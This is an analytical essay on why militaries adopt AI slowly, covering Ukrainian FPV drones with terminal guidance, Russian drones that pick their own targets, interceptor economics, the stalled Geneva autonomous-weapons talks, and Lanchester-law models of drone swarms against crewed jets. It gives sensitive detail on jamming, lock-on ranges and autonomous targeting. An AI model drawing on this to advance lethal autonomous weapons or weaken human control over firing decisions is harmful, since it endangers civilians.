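Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, asks why the US military adopts AI slowly even when its leaders demand speed. Using autonomous drones as his main case, he groups the obstacles into eight kinds and considers what would happen to each in a total war against an equal such as China.

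| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent help, but some problems remain |
| Culture | The Army went on pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones while some units left the drones at home | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices managed one small attack drone, one for the aircraft and one for the munition | Much faster |
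| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industry | Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers | The worst shortages remain |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter flew a year after its contract, then took six more years to clear for operations | Faster, with a minimum standard |
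| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to use them | Still hard |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Faster, but commanders keep their authority for now |

The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023, promising several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds of drones, most of them a model that costs about $100,000 each. The programme ran into several obstacles, but two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy in particular, because the money came through the individual services, which insisted on their usual contracts.

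Steckler's most telling example against the race argument is the captain of an American warship who, during the fighting against the Houthis in 2024, put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Under the race argument, a commander facing fast missiles would be expected to accept a machine that nobody fully trusts. One ship proves little, but Ukraine offers similar evidence on a larger scale. It has cut the approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, yet it still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. According to Steckler, people continue to outperform the fully autonomous systems available, and Ukraine seems to have reached the same conclusion.

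His evidence does not show that people will stay in control. Seven of the eight barriers slow the arrival of equipment. Only oversight directly concerns who decides to fire, and it is the easiest to remove because it depends on what leaders order. Pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire, compared with up to an hour in Afghanistan more than a decade later. That difference did not require any new equipment. Hegseth has already complained of "overbearing rules of engagement".

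Drones are also a hard case for AI adoption, as Steckler himself says. Software needs no motors or batteries from China, and Maven was in wide use while Replicator was still falling short of its goals. If humans first lose control in targeting software, most of the barriers in the table will do little to prevent it.

### Lindsay on data and judgment

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, thinks the slow progress has a deeper cause. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that present-day AI makes predictions, meaning that it fills in missing information from stored information. A program can give the probability of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet, which Lindsay calls judgment. When prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

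Both depend on stable institutions. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because its maps follow a standard, it has records of many earlier trips, and everyone agrees on what a successful trip is. In war the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, so old data may mislead. People on the same side also disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

Lindsay compares war with eight conditions under which machine learning works well, listed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that war meets very few. One condition is that what the machine is learning should not change quickly, so if AI does speed up war, its training data will go out of date sooner. War comes closest to meeting the condition that users tolerate errors, because commanders already accept that some bombs miss.

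He also repeats a warning from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas observed that military software became reliable because programmers fixed it in the field, and some flew to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand.

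On this theory, AI should do best where an army most resembles a civilian office, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. The record so far fits the theory quite well. Patriot's software was good at recognising ballistic missiles, which fly in predictable ways, but bad at telling friendly aircraft from threats in a crowded sky. Maven speeds up staff work that ran on standard forms and procedures. In the most likely account of the Minab strike, the failure began with outdated data.

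Lindsay listed long chains of reasoning among the things that machine learning handles badly, but newer models handle them far better. His suggestion that armies of autonomous robots "may be simply impossible" is now harder to defend. His argument about data still holds, because even a model that reasons well cannot detect from a three-year-old photograph that the building has since become a school.

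The more serious difficulty for the race argument is that Lindsay explains where AI will work, while Robert Work asked about machines that make bad decisions but win because they are faster. If a military uses AI where it performs poorly, Lindsay's theory predicts accidents rather than restraint, and a strategy that rewards using AI makes such use more likely.

### Geneva, November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. More than 120 countries, a coalition of roughly 270 campaign groups and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Guterres calls such weapons "politically unacceptable". Russia and the United States have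 resisted a binding treaty. The conference ended without a binding treaty, and the question carried over to 2028.

The simplest explanation is that members of the convention decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a decision. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia was one of the three, and it could have blocked a similar decision in Geneva on its own.

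The consensus rule explains how a few states can block a treaty, but not why they want to. In 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, with the major powers in agreement. Those weapons offered little that armies could not get in other ways. Countries that lose patience with consensus can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty made that way would probably leave out the countries most likely to start a speed race.

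The difficulty of verification is a better reason for a state to hesitate over a treaty, since inspectors cannot rule out that a weapon will later be switched to autonomous mode. A government might learn that its rival had cheated only after fighting had begun. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, but countries can accept that when cheating would gain little. They badly need inspections when reacting more slowly than a rival could lose them a war.

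In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both rivals do better if both stay at human pace than if both use machines. A government driven only by race pressure should therefore want a treaty and put its effort into demanding inspections, which is not what the US did. Opposing a binding treaty altogether makes more sense for a government that expects to win the race or dislikes outside limits of any kind. Hegseth's strategy emphasizes dominance and an existing American lead, which seems to fit the expectation of winning better. The treatment of Anthropic may suggest a dislike of outside limits, although a government in a race would also refuse to limit itself alone.

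China's position shows how little a ban might restrain. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It then proposed a definition of these weapons with five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and a ban based on that definition would not cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode or a drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link.

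Mistrust that inspections cannot easily resolve probably explains more of the deadlock than fear of reacting too slowly. The consensus rule lets a few governments avoid saying which of the two motivates them. Until the talks produce something binding, national rules matter most. The June memorandum requires American officials to review theirs again in 2027, before the Geneva talks are due to return to the question.

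## Cheap drones and interceptors in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, and people fly most of them by hand. Some now carry software that finishes an attack after the pilot loses contact. The software is cheap, and soldiers and manufacturers credit it with large savings, so the war in Ukraine is a good case for examining whether AI makes fighting cheaper. Speed has also contributed less to the pressure to hand control to machines there than one would expect from the race argument.

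### How a pilot loses a drone

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, typically a quadcopter with propellers 7 to 10 inches across. It carries a camera and an explosive. The pilot watches the video and steers by radio until the drone hits something and explodes. Unlike a consumer drone, it does little to stabilise itself, so the pilot has to control its tilt, rotation and thrust throughout the flight.

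Most flights by small, cheap FPV drones fail. Ukrainian operators put the success rate at 10 to 15 percent, and at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck going 40 miles an hour moves 35 to 55 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

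Jamming is the other main cause. A jammer transmits strong noise on the frequencies the drone uses, drowning out the pilot's commands or the satellite-navigation signal. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance, which is when the pilot has to aim. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

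### Finishing the attack without the pilot

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that fits on the front of an ordinary FPV drone and consists of a camera and a small computer. The pilot still flies the drone to the area and finds the target on the screen. The pilot then flips a switch, and the software puts a red square around the target and takes over. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone.

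A rival kit, ZIR, locks on from about a kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer, so the drone no longer needs its radio link by the time the jamming starts. VGI-9, another widely used system, has a cruise mode for jamming that starts before lock-on. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

Under the US definitions, a person is still in the loop because the pilot chose the target. But if the link is down, nobody can call the drone back. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that locks on from a kilometre away takes 50 seconds to arrive, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. Artillery has always carried the same risk, because crews cannot recall a shell after firing it.

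Jamming explains this step towards autonomy better than reaction time does. According to Steckler, a growing number of drones are connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable, which protects the signal from jamming but doesn't help the pilot react faster. Armies would have little use for the cable if slow human reactions were the main problem. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) likewise describes Russian guidance software as a practical response to jamming. The software's advantage over cable is weight, since a long cable reduces a drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry.

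Reaction time matters against moving vehicles, where video delay may make a manual hit impossible. But the pilot's own radio link causes that delay, not a faster enemy machine.

In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoglu takes the opposite view and describes a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". That may accurately describe how quickly data now moves between units, but it describes the war poorly because pilots fly most of the drones manually.

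### Drones with no pilot

Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one pilot, and that many needed a crew. Almost all of them did need a pilot, but there was probably at least one exception.

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a 3-kilogram warhead and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. According to Bondar, the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment. Their onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, reportedly runs an object-recognition model called YOLOv5 to search for and select targets. Without a radio, the drone has no control link to jam, but an operator can't order it to stop.

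The missing modem is good evidence that nobody controls these drones after launch. Bondar's evidence that they choose targets as a group is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together, but the drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, chose its own target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three civilians. The standard Molniya guidance that Bondar describes only follows a target that an operator has locked on to. If the report is right, Russia has enabled at least some Molniyas to choose their own targets.

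Russia has added human control to its main long-range weapon, the Shahed drone, whereas a simple race towards autonomy would have reduced it. The original Shahed flew to a fixed point and had no link to an operator after launch. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how Russian engineers changed it. In November 2023 one was found with a phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. In the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting radios that relay signals from drone to drone, and by early 2026 an operator could watch live video and redirect the drone in flight. Russia made these changes because an operator can find targets whose coordinates weren't known before launch.

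Ukraine can try to jam the new link, though, which may in time push Russia back towards onboard software. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thinks AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

### What each arrival costs

CSIS reports that guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The cost per drone that reaches its target is the price of one drone divided by that share.

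The prices are less certain. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian FPV drone that costs about $500 with guidance included. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module cost $50 to $100, while Steckler gives $300. A similar drone without guidance would therefore cost between $200 and $450. The table uses the midpoint of each range of success rates.

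| | Ordinary pilot, 15% arrive | Skilled pilot, 40% arrive | With guidance, 75% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance costs $50 (plain drone $450) | $3,000 | $1,125 | $667 |
| Guidance costs $300 (plain drone $200) | $1,333 | $500 | $667 |

Guidance cuts the cost per arrival by between a half and nearly four-fifths for an ordinary pilot, but a $300 module raises that cost by a third for a skilled pilot with a $200 drone. The module saves money only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the drone's price, so it is worth most to the least experienced crews.

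The success rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules, and there was no controlled trial. Guidance also probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because it can't help a drone that crashes before the pilot has found a target.

A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it. CSIS found that guided drones usually hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. Suppose that drones aimed by hand destroy the target half the times they reach it, and drones guided by software do so a quarter of the time. With a $50 module, guidance still cuts the cost per target destroyed from $6,000 to about $2,700. With a $300 module, both methods cost about $2,700, so guidance saves no money.

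### The price of stopping a Shahed

Ukraine now stops many Shaheds with small, fast drones that ram them or explode beside them. The usual argument that long-range drones bankrupt the defender assumes that each interception costs far more than the drone. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) prices a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and argues that even a high interception rate is a losing proposition if each interception costs ten to a hundred times as much. The ratio is even higher with Patriot missiles.

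Cost estimates for these interceptors vary. The maker of the Sting, a leading model, told Fox News that it can build one for as little as $1,400 (WHMI, *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses*). A defence ministry adviser put the average cost at up to $3,000 (NV, *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026*, 2026). Zelenskyy put it at $3,000 to $5,000 per interceptor and about $10,000 per Shahed shot down, since one interceptor is often not enough (Euromaidan Press, *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026*, 2026).

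His estimate may be too low. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports about 6,300 interceptor flights in February and more than 1,500 Russian drones destroyed, or roughly four flights per drone. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives a success rate above 60 percent. Both figures could be right if the council leaves out flights that never found a target. Some interceptors may also have returned unused, which would lower the cost.

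These are the cost-exchange ratios for a $35,000 Shahed, assuming that one missile is enough:

| What stops the Shahed | Defender spends | Attacker's spending per defender's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 1 cent |
| One NASAMS missile | $1,000,000 | 3.5 cents |
| Interceptor drones, four flights at $4,000 | $16,000 | $2.19 |
| Interceptor drones, Zelenskyy's estimate | $10,000 | $3.50 |

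When the defender uses interceptor drones, the attacker spends more than the defender. Decoys reduce the defender's cost advantage. About a third of the drones in Russian mass attacks are decoys, so a defender who can't tell them from real ones has to stop three drones for every two real ones. On Zelenskyy's estimate, that raises the cost of stopping each real Shahed to $15,000.

Unused interceptors could matter more. Ukrainian units received over 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January. That is about 45,000 a month, seven times as many as flew in February. The two counts may not cover the same units, and a stored interceptor isn't wasted if it flies later. But at $4,000 each, a month's deliveries cost $180 million, or $120,000 for each of 1,500 kills, which would put the cost ratio back in Russia's favour. Ukraine's advantage therefore depends on using its interceptors before the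 Russian drones change.

### What happened to Russia's cost per strike

Better defence also makes each successful attack more expensive. Using data to December 2024, CSIS estimates that each target struck cost $350,000 with the Shahed and about $1 million with the Russian Kh-22 missile. The Kh-22 reached its target 94.6 percent of the time and Russia's Iskander-M missile 89.9 percent, much more often than the drones.

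The drones' success rate later rose and then fell. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* found that nearly 20 percent were getting through, and attributed this to overlapping flight paths and higher altitudes. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 91 percent of all drones without jet engines during one week in late November 2026. In early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 percent, depending on the weather (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

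| | Share that get through | Cost of each drone that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, to December 2024 | 10% | $350,000 |
| CSIS, later estimate | nearly 20% | about $175,000 |
| Vivdych, one week in November 2026 | 9% | $390,000 |
| Drapatyi, December 2026 | 5% or less | $700,000 or more |

These figures use a fixed drone price of $35,000, and the later ones count every drone that gets past the defences as a hit. On those assumptions, a Kh-22 becomes the cheaper way to hit a target worth a missile if fewer than 3.5 percent of drones get through, a threshold that falls within Drapatyi's range.

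### What the ratio leaves out

The cost-exchange ratio is the same whether a Shahed is heading for a power station or an empty field. Suppose a drone that gets through has an even chance of destroying a $3 million transformer. Letting it through costs $1.5 million on average, so it makes sense to spend $10,000 on interceptors or even $1 million on a NASAMS missile, but not $4 million on a Patriot missile, although protecting a hospital full of patients would justify any of them.

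Supply matters as much as price. According to CSIS, American industry was making 48 of the Patriot's PAC-3 missiles a month, even after doubling production. Russia was launching 350 to 500 drones a day in March 2026, by Zelenskyy's count. If Ukraine had fired one PAC-3 at each drone, a month's production would have lasted two or three hours, leaving none for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones can't stop. A cheap interceptor's greatest value may be in saving a Patriot missile for a target that needs one, a benefit the cost ratio doesn't include.

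The price of an interceptor also leaves out the network of radars, microphones and crews it depends on, which Ukraine has to pay for whether or not a Shahed comes. A commander in Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, told Air Force Times that sensors were the main obstacle: "We just need better radar."

### Jet engines and shorter warning

Russia responded to the interceptors with faster, jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Russia launched 2,730 in September, and Ukraine stopped about 55 percent. By December, Drapatyi was reporting that Ukraine stopped at least 80 percent.

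Ukraine's propeller-driven interceptors reach at most 280 miles per hour, according to War on the Rocks. At that speed, an interceptor chasing an ordinary Shahed flying at 150 miles per hour closes the last kilometre in about 17 seconds. The jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 311 miles per hour, according to CSIS, so the interceptor can't catch it from behind and has to meet it head-on. The last kilometre then takes less than four seconds, and a two-second video delay would use up half of that time.

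Reaction time does create pressure to automate here, as it did in missile defence, because the incoming weapon is faster. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, describes the result as a contest over reaction time. But so far, much of Ukraine's response has relied on human pilots. Drapatyi said that piloted F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of all jet-powered drones.

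Using F-16s to stop jet-powered drones is expensive. Of every 100 such drones, F-16s stop about 40, other defences stop another 40, and 20 get through. Suppose each F-16 kill takes one AIM-9X missile, which CSIS prices at slightly over $1 million, and every other kill costs $10,000. The average cost per drone stopped is then about $505,000, and the F-16s account for 99 percent of the total. Guns or cheaper rockets would reduce that average. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of stopping a single jet drone at between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon.

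Russia's new jet drones have restored the attacker's chances of success, but they have made both attack and defence more expensive. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that they lack the main advantage of the earlier drones, their low cost, and that the contest is draining both countries' budgets.

A good ratio is also a poor measure of safety. Ukraine was stopping nearly all ordinary Shaheds by late 2026, yet 2026 was the deadliest year for its civilians since 2022. Ballistic missiles and jet drones were getting through, and the UN counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in October than a year earlier.

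### Drone boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine's attacks at sea destroyed the most value relative to their cost. Ukraine had almost no navy left when it began sending small drone boats packed with explosives against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. In February and March 2024, the boats sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*.

The Magura V5, the type of drone boat used, costs roughly $250,000. Even an attack with ten of them costs about $2.5 million, while the ship it sinks is worth tens of millions. This agrees with Scharre's totals for the whole campaign. Ukraine gained more than the value of the ships, because Russia moved much of its fleet away from Crimea and Ukraine could export grain by sea again.

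Ukraine's success against Russia's Black Sea Fleet came partly from cruise missiles, which sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in 2022 and later struck its headquarters in Sevastopol. AI contributed very little, because pilots steered the drone boats by camera and satellite link.

The boats are also becoming more elaborate. Bondar mentions a later model, the Magura V7, that reportedly carries American Sidewinder missiles to defend itself against aircraft. Like Russia's jet engines, the missiles make a cheap weapon more capable but also more expensive.

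### How much of the saving is due to AI

The savings often credited to AI come from foam, plywood and consumer electronics. The clearest comparison is between two Russian attack drones, the Lancet and the Molniya, which Bondar considers similar in capability. The Lancet costs about $50,000, while the basic Molniya started at about $300. Both can use machine vision in the final approach, so AI can't explain the difference in price. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garage workshops, with a simple airframe and parts that anyone can buy.

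The earlier figures for FPV drones allow a rough division of the credit. If three-quarters of Lancets arrive, each arrival costs about $67,000. Switching to a $450 drone without guidance reduces that to $3,000, even though only 15 percent arrive. Adding a $50 module reduces it to $667. Cheap hardware has cut the cost by a factor of 22 and AI by a factor of 4.5. In dollars, the hardware accounts for about 96 percent of the saving, even on the module price that is kinder to AI. (An FPV drone may do less damage than a Lancet, which would reduce the hardware's share.)

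An army that already uses cheap drones would care more about the second step, which cuts its remaining cost by more than three-quarters. But that step came late: in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half of 1 percent of the nearly 2 million built that year. AI therefore contributed almost nothing to the low cost of drone warfare up to then. The use of AI in drones has grown since, and every version of the Molniya in mass production now has basic machine vision.

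AI has done even less for the interceptors. The commander in Lazar's Group said, "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working," and his pilots mostly fly by hand. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) reports that the Sting, which costs $2,000 to $2,500, leads more expensive semi-autonomous rivals. The Sting's maker says its success rate rose from about 70 to 90 percent, and credits experienced pilots and radar teams, as well as better ground control.

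Cheap parts also keep down the price of the AI. Steckler points out that American weapons have had terminal guidance, the ability to home in on a chosen target, for decades. It now costs less because a small commercial computer can run vision software that anyone can download. Bondar found that most of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones were ordinary commercial electronics, and that American companies had made 57 percent of the processors among those components.

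The saving most clearly due to AI is in people's time. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a guided drone in half an hour to a day, whereas flying one by hand takes many hours of practice. An ordinary pilot needs nearly seven flights for each drone that reaches its target without guidance, and between one and two with it. A Ukrainian commander could therefore put fewer pilots in danger or attack five times as many targets with the same number of pilots. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and more targets than it can reach, so it has strong reasons to attack more targets, which would not reduce its drone budget.

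## Uncrewed combat aircraft against crewed jets

The cheap drones used in Ukraine cannot replace a fighter jet, which covers hundreds of miles at high speed and shoots down other aircraft with missiles. Uncrewed jets that might do part of that work are now entering production. They raise the question of whether many cheap aircraft can beat a few expensive ones for less money.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) think AI makes this more likely. Their RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their main example of the first contest, in which 950 simpler drones defeat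 300 autonomous jets, even though each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone.

### What an air force saves without pilots

A crewed fighter needs a cockpit, an ejection seat and an oxygen supply. All of this adds weight, and a heavier aircraft needs a bigger engine and more fuel. The air force also has to train the pilot, which takes years.

Peacetime flying may cost more than the aircraft itself. A jet that flew 200 hours a year at $30,000 an hour, mostly to keep its pilots in practice, would cost $180 million to fly over 30 years. That is more than twice the price of an F-35, which ScienceBlog gives as about $80 million. Software does not need practice flights, so Heitzenrater and colleagues suggest treating uncrewed aircraft more like missiles, which armed forces store for years and test occasionally. At 20 hours a year and the same hourly rate, flying would cost $18 million over the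 same period. An air force would save less if its drones had to fight alongside crewed jets, because the jets' pilots would need to practise with them.

The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. That ratio doesn't isolate the savings from removing the pilot, because the Valkyrie is also much smaller and slower than a J-20, and an air force could save money with a small, slow crewed aircraft too.

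### Lanchester's square law

The RAND example uses equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. They assume that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft and moves on to another target after each kill.

Suppose each drone shoots down an average of 0.01 jets a minute and each jet shoots down 0.09 drones. In the first minute, the 950 drones destroy 9.5 jets and the 300 jets destroy 27 drones. The drone side loses more aircraft but a smaller share of its force, 2.8 percent against 3.2 percent. The jets therefore start the next minute having lost a larger share of their firepower than the drones, and the gap keeps widening.

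| Minutes | Jets left | Drones left | 9 × jets squared | Drones squared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 950 | 810,000 | 902,500 | 92,500 |
| 20 | 154 | 553 | 213,500 | 306,000 | 92,500 |
| 40 | 65 | 362 | 38,300 | 130,800 | 92,500 |
| 60 | about 1 | 304 | about 0 | 92,500 | 92,500 |

The last column stays the same throughout, which can be explained with simple algebra. There are D drones and J jets, and in a very short time each drone destroys a tiny fraction, s, of a jet. Together, the drones destroy sD jets in that time. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, so the jets destroy 9sJ drones.

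When a number falls slightly, its square falls by about twice the number times the drop. For example, going from 100 to 99 takes the square from 10,000 to 9,801, a fall of 199, which is close to 2 × 100 × 1. So D squared falls by 2 × D × 9sJ, or 18sDJ. Nine times J squared falls by 9 × 2 × J × sD, which is also 18sDJ, so the difference between them stays the same. When the last jet is gone, D squared is 92,500, which leaves 304 drones.

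A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more aircraft, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. The drone side therefore needs only three times as many aircraft, or 900, to offset a ninefold advantage in lethality.

Heitzenrater and colleagues take the factor of nine from 1945, when they estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had about that advantage over the American P-51D, a propeller aircraft. They suggest that a ninefold advantage is probably near the limit of what one side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. But the Me 262's defeat is a poor test of the equations, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and Allied fighters often attacked the jets during takeoff or landing.

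ScienceBlog says the swarm wins "every time". It does in the equations, which don't include chance, but the margin is small. The jets would win if they were 10.1 times as lethal instead of nine, and nobody can predict the lethality of an untested aircraft to within 12 percent.

### What the two fleets cost

The drone fleet has 3.2 times as many aircraft, so it costs less if one jet costs more than 3.2 times as much as one drone. A ratio of 4.7 would easily meet that condition. The table prices each jet at $80 million. It prices each drone at $17 million (the jet price divided by 4.7) and at two other prices, given later, for American combat drones.

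| Fleet | Price of one aircraft | Price of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 300 jets | $80 million | $24.0 billion |
| 950 drones | $17 million | $16.2 billion |
| 950 drones | $25 million | $23.8 billion |
| 950 drones | $30 million | $28.5 billion |

At $17 million per drone, the winning fleet costs a third less than the losing one. But the price ratio of 4.7 compares a drone with a crewed J-20, while ScienceBlog describes both fleets in the example as autonomous. The losing fleet's jets should therefore also be cheaper than crewed ones. If leaving out the pilot cuts their price by a third, to about $53 million, 300 of them cost $16 billion, which eliminates the drone fleet's cost advantage.

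The purchase price also excludes the tankers, escorts and forward bases that the Mitchell Institute's *Cost per Effect* (2026) would count. Small drones are more likely than large jets to need support to reach distant targets.

### When the better aircraft win

Lanchester's linear law gives the opposite result. It describes fighting in separate duels, in which extra aircraft have to wait their turn. If a jet wins nine duels for each one it loses, 300 jets can destroy 2,700 drones. They would destroy all 950 drones and lose about 106 jets, leaving about 194.

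ScienceBlog describes the expensive jets as destroying nine enemies for every jet lost, which fits the linear law better than the square law. Under the square law, the 300 jets in the example destroy only 646 drones, about two for each jet lost.

The choice of law matters even more with equal budgets. At the ratio of 4.7, a jet costs as much as 4.7 drones. To be the better buy, it has to be more than 22 times as lethal as a drone under the square law (4.7 squared), but only more than 4.7 times as lethal under the linear law.

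The linear law also applies when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets. A larger force then fires more shots but also gives the enemy more targets to hit by chance, so its numbers no longer reduce each unit's risk of being hit.

Air combat has features of both. Long-range missiles and shared radar data let many aircraft attack the same target, as the square law assumes. That assumption holds less well against a stealth jet, because drones that cannot detect it add no firepower but are still easy targets.

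Distance can also weaken the advantage of numbers. Suppose the 950 drones can reach the battle only in two equal waves of 475. Even under the square law, the jets destroy the first wave and have 255 left, then destroy the second and have 200 left. The drones would have won if they had arrived together, but in two waves they are all lost and destroy only a third of the jets. In the Pacific, where bases are few and far apart, getting all the drones to the battle at once may be harder than building them.

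Limited ammunition helps the drones. Lanchester's equations assume that aircraft never run out, but if each jet carries six missiles and half of them hit, the 300 jets can destroy at most 900 drones before returning to rearm. The remaining 50 drones could then attack aircraft that cannot shoot back. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, supplements Lanchester's equations with salvo equations by Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer. These treat combat as an exchange of volleys, which suits missile fights better than Lanchester's assumption of a steady rate of fire.

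The RAND team's work on hiding and finding also weakens the case for the square law. They expect AI to run "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. They note that no known method is always fast at combining data from many sensors into one picture, so more computing power may not clear up the confusion. If neither side can reliably find its targets, more of the fighting will follow the linear law, which favours quality. Cheap drones would still be useful as decoys.

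*Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, makes a broader case for superior aircraft. It calls the American move towards cheaper drones a "wager", and argues that high-performance weapons also cause "virtual attrition". An enemy who fears a very good fighter may keep his tankers farther back, or use jets as escorts instead of sending them to drop bombs. This reduces his combat power without destroying any aircraft, so Lanchester's equations, which count only aircraft destroyed, leave it out.

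The RAND example shows that drones can beat crewed jets for less money if they arrive together, can find their enemies and cost less than about a third as much as the jets. It gives no reason to expect that a particular air force will meet those conditions.

### What pilotless aircraft have cost so far

The best evidence on actual costs comes from surveillance aircraft. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, with the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737. The drone's recurring costs, which cover operation and support, were 38 percent lower per flying hour. With the purchase price included, the difference fell to 17 percent.

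The drone was also cheaper to buy. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) gives the average acquisition cost as $239 million for an RQ-4 and $307 million for a P-8. But most of the drone's cost advantage disappeared because the budget office expected the RQ-4 to have a shorter life. As an illustration, suppose the P-8 costs $30,000 an hour to operate and its purchase price adds $12,000 for each hour it flies over its lifetime.

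| Per flying hour | P-8 | RQ-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring cost | $30,000 | $18,600 |
| Purchase price, spread over the aircraft's life | $12,000 | about $16,300 |
| Total | $42,000 | about $34,900 |
| Hours flown in a lifetime, as these figures imply | about 26,000 | about 15,000 |

The RQ-4 costs 22 percent less to buy but about a third more to buy per hour of use.

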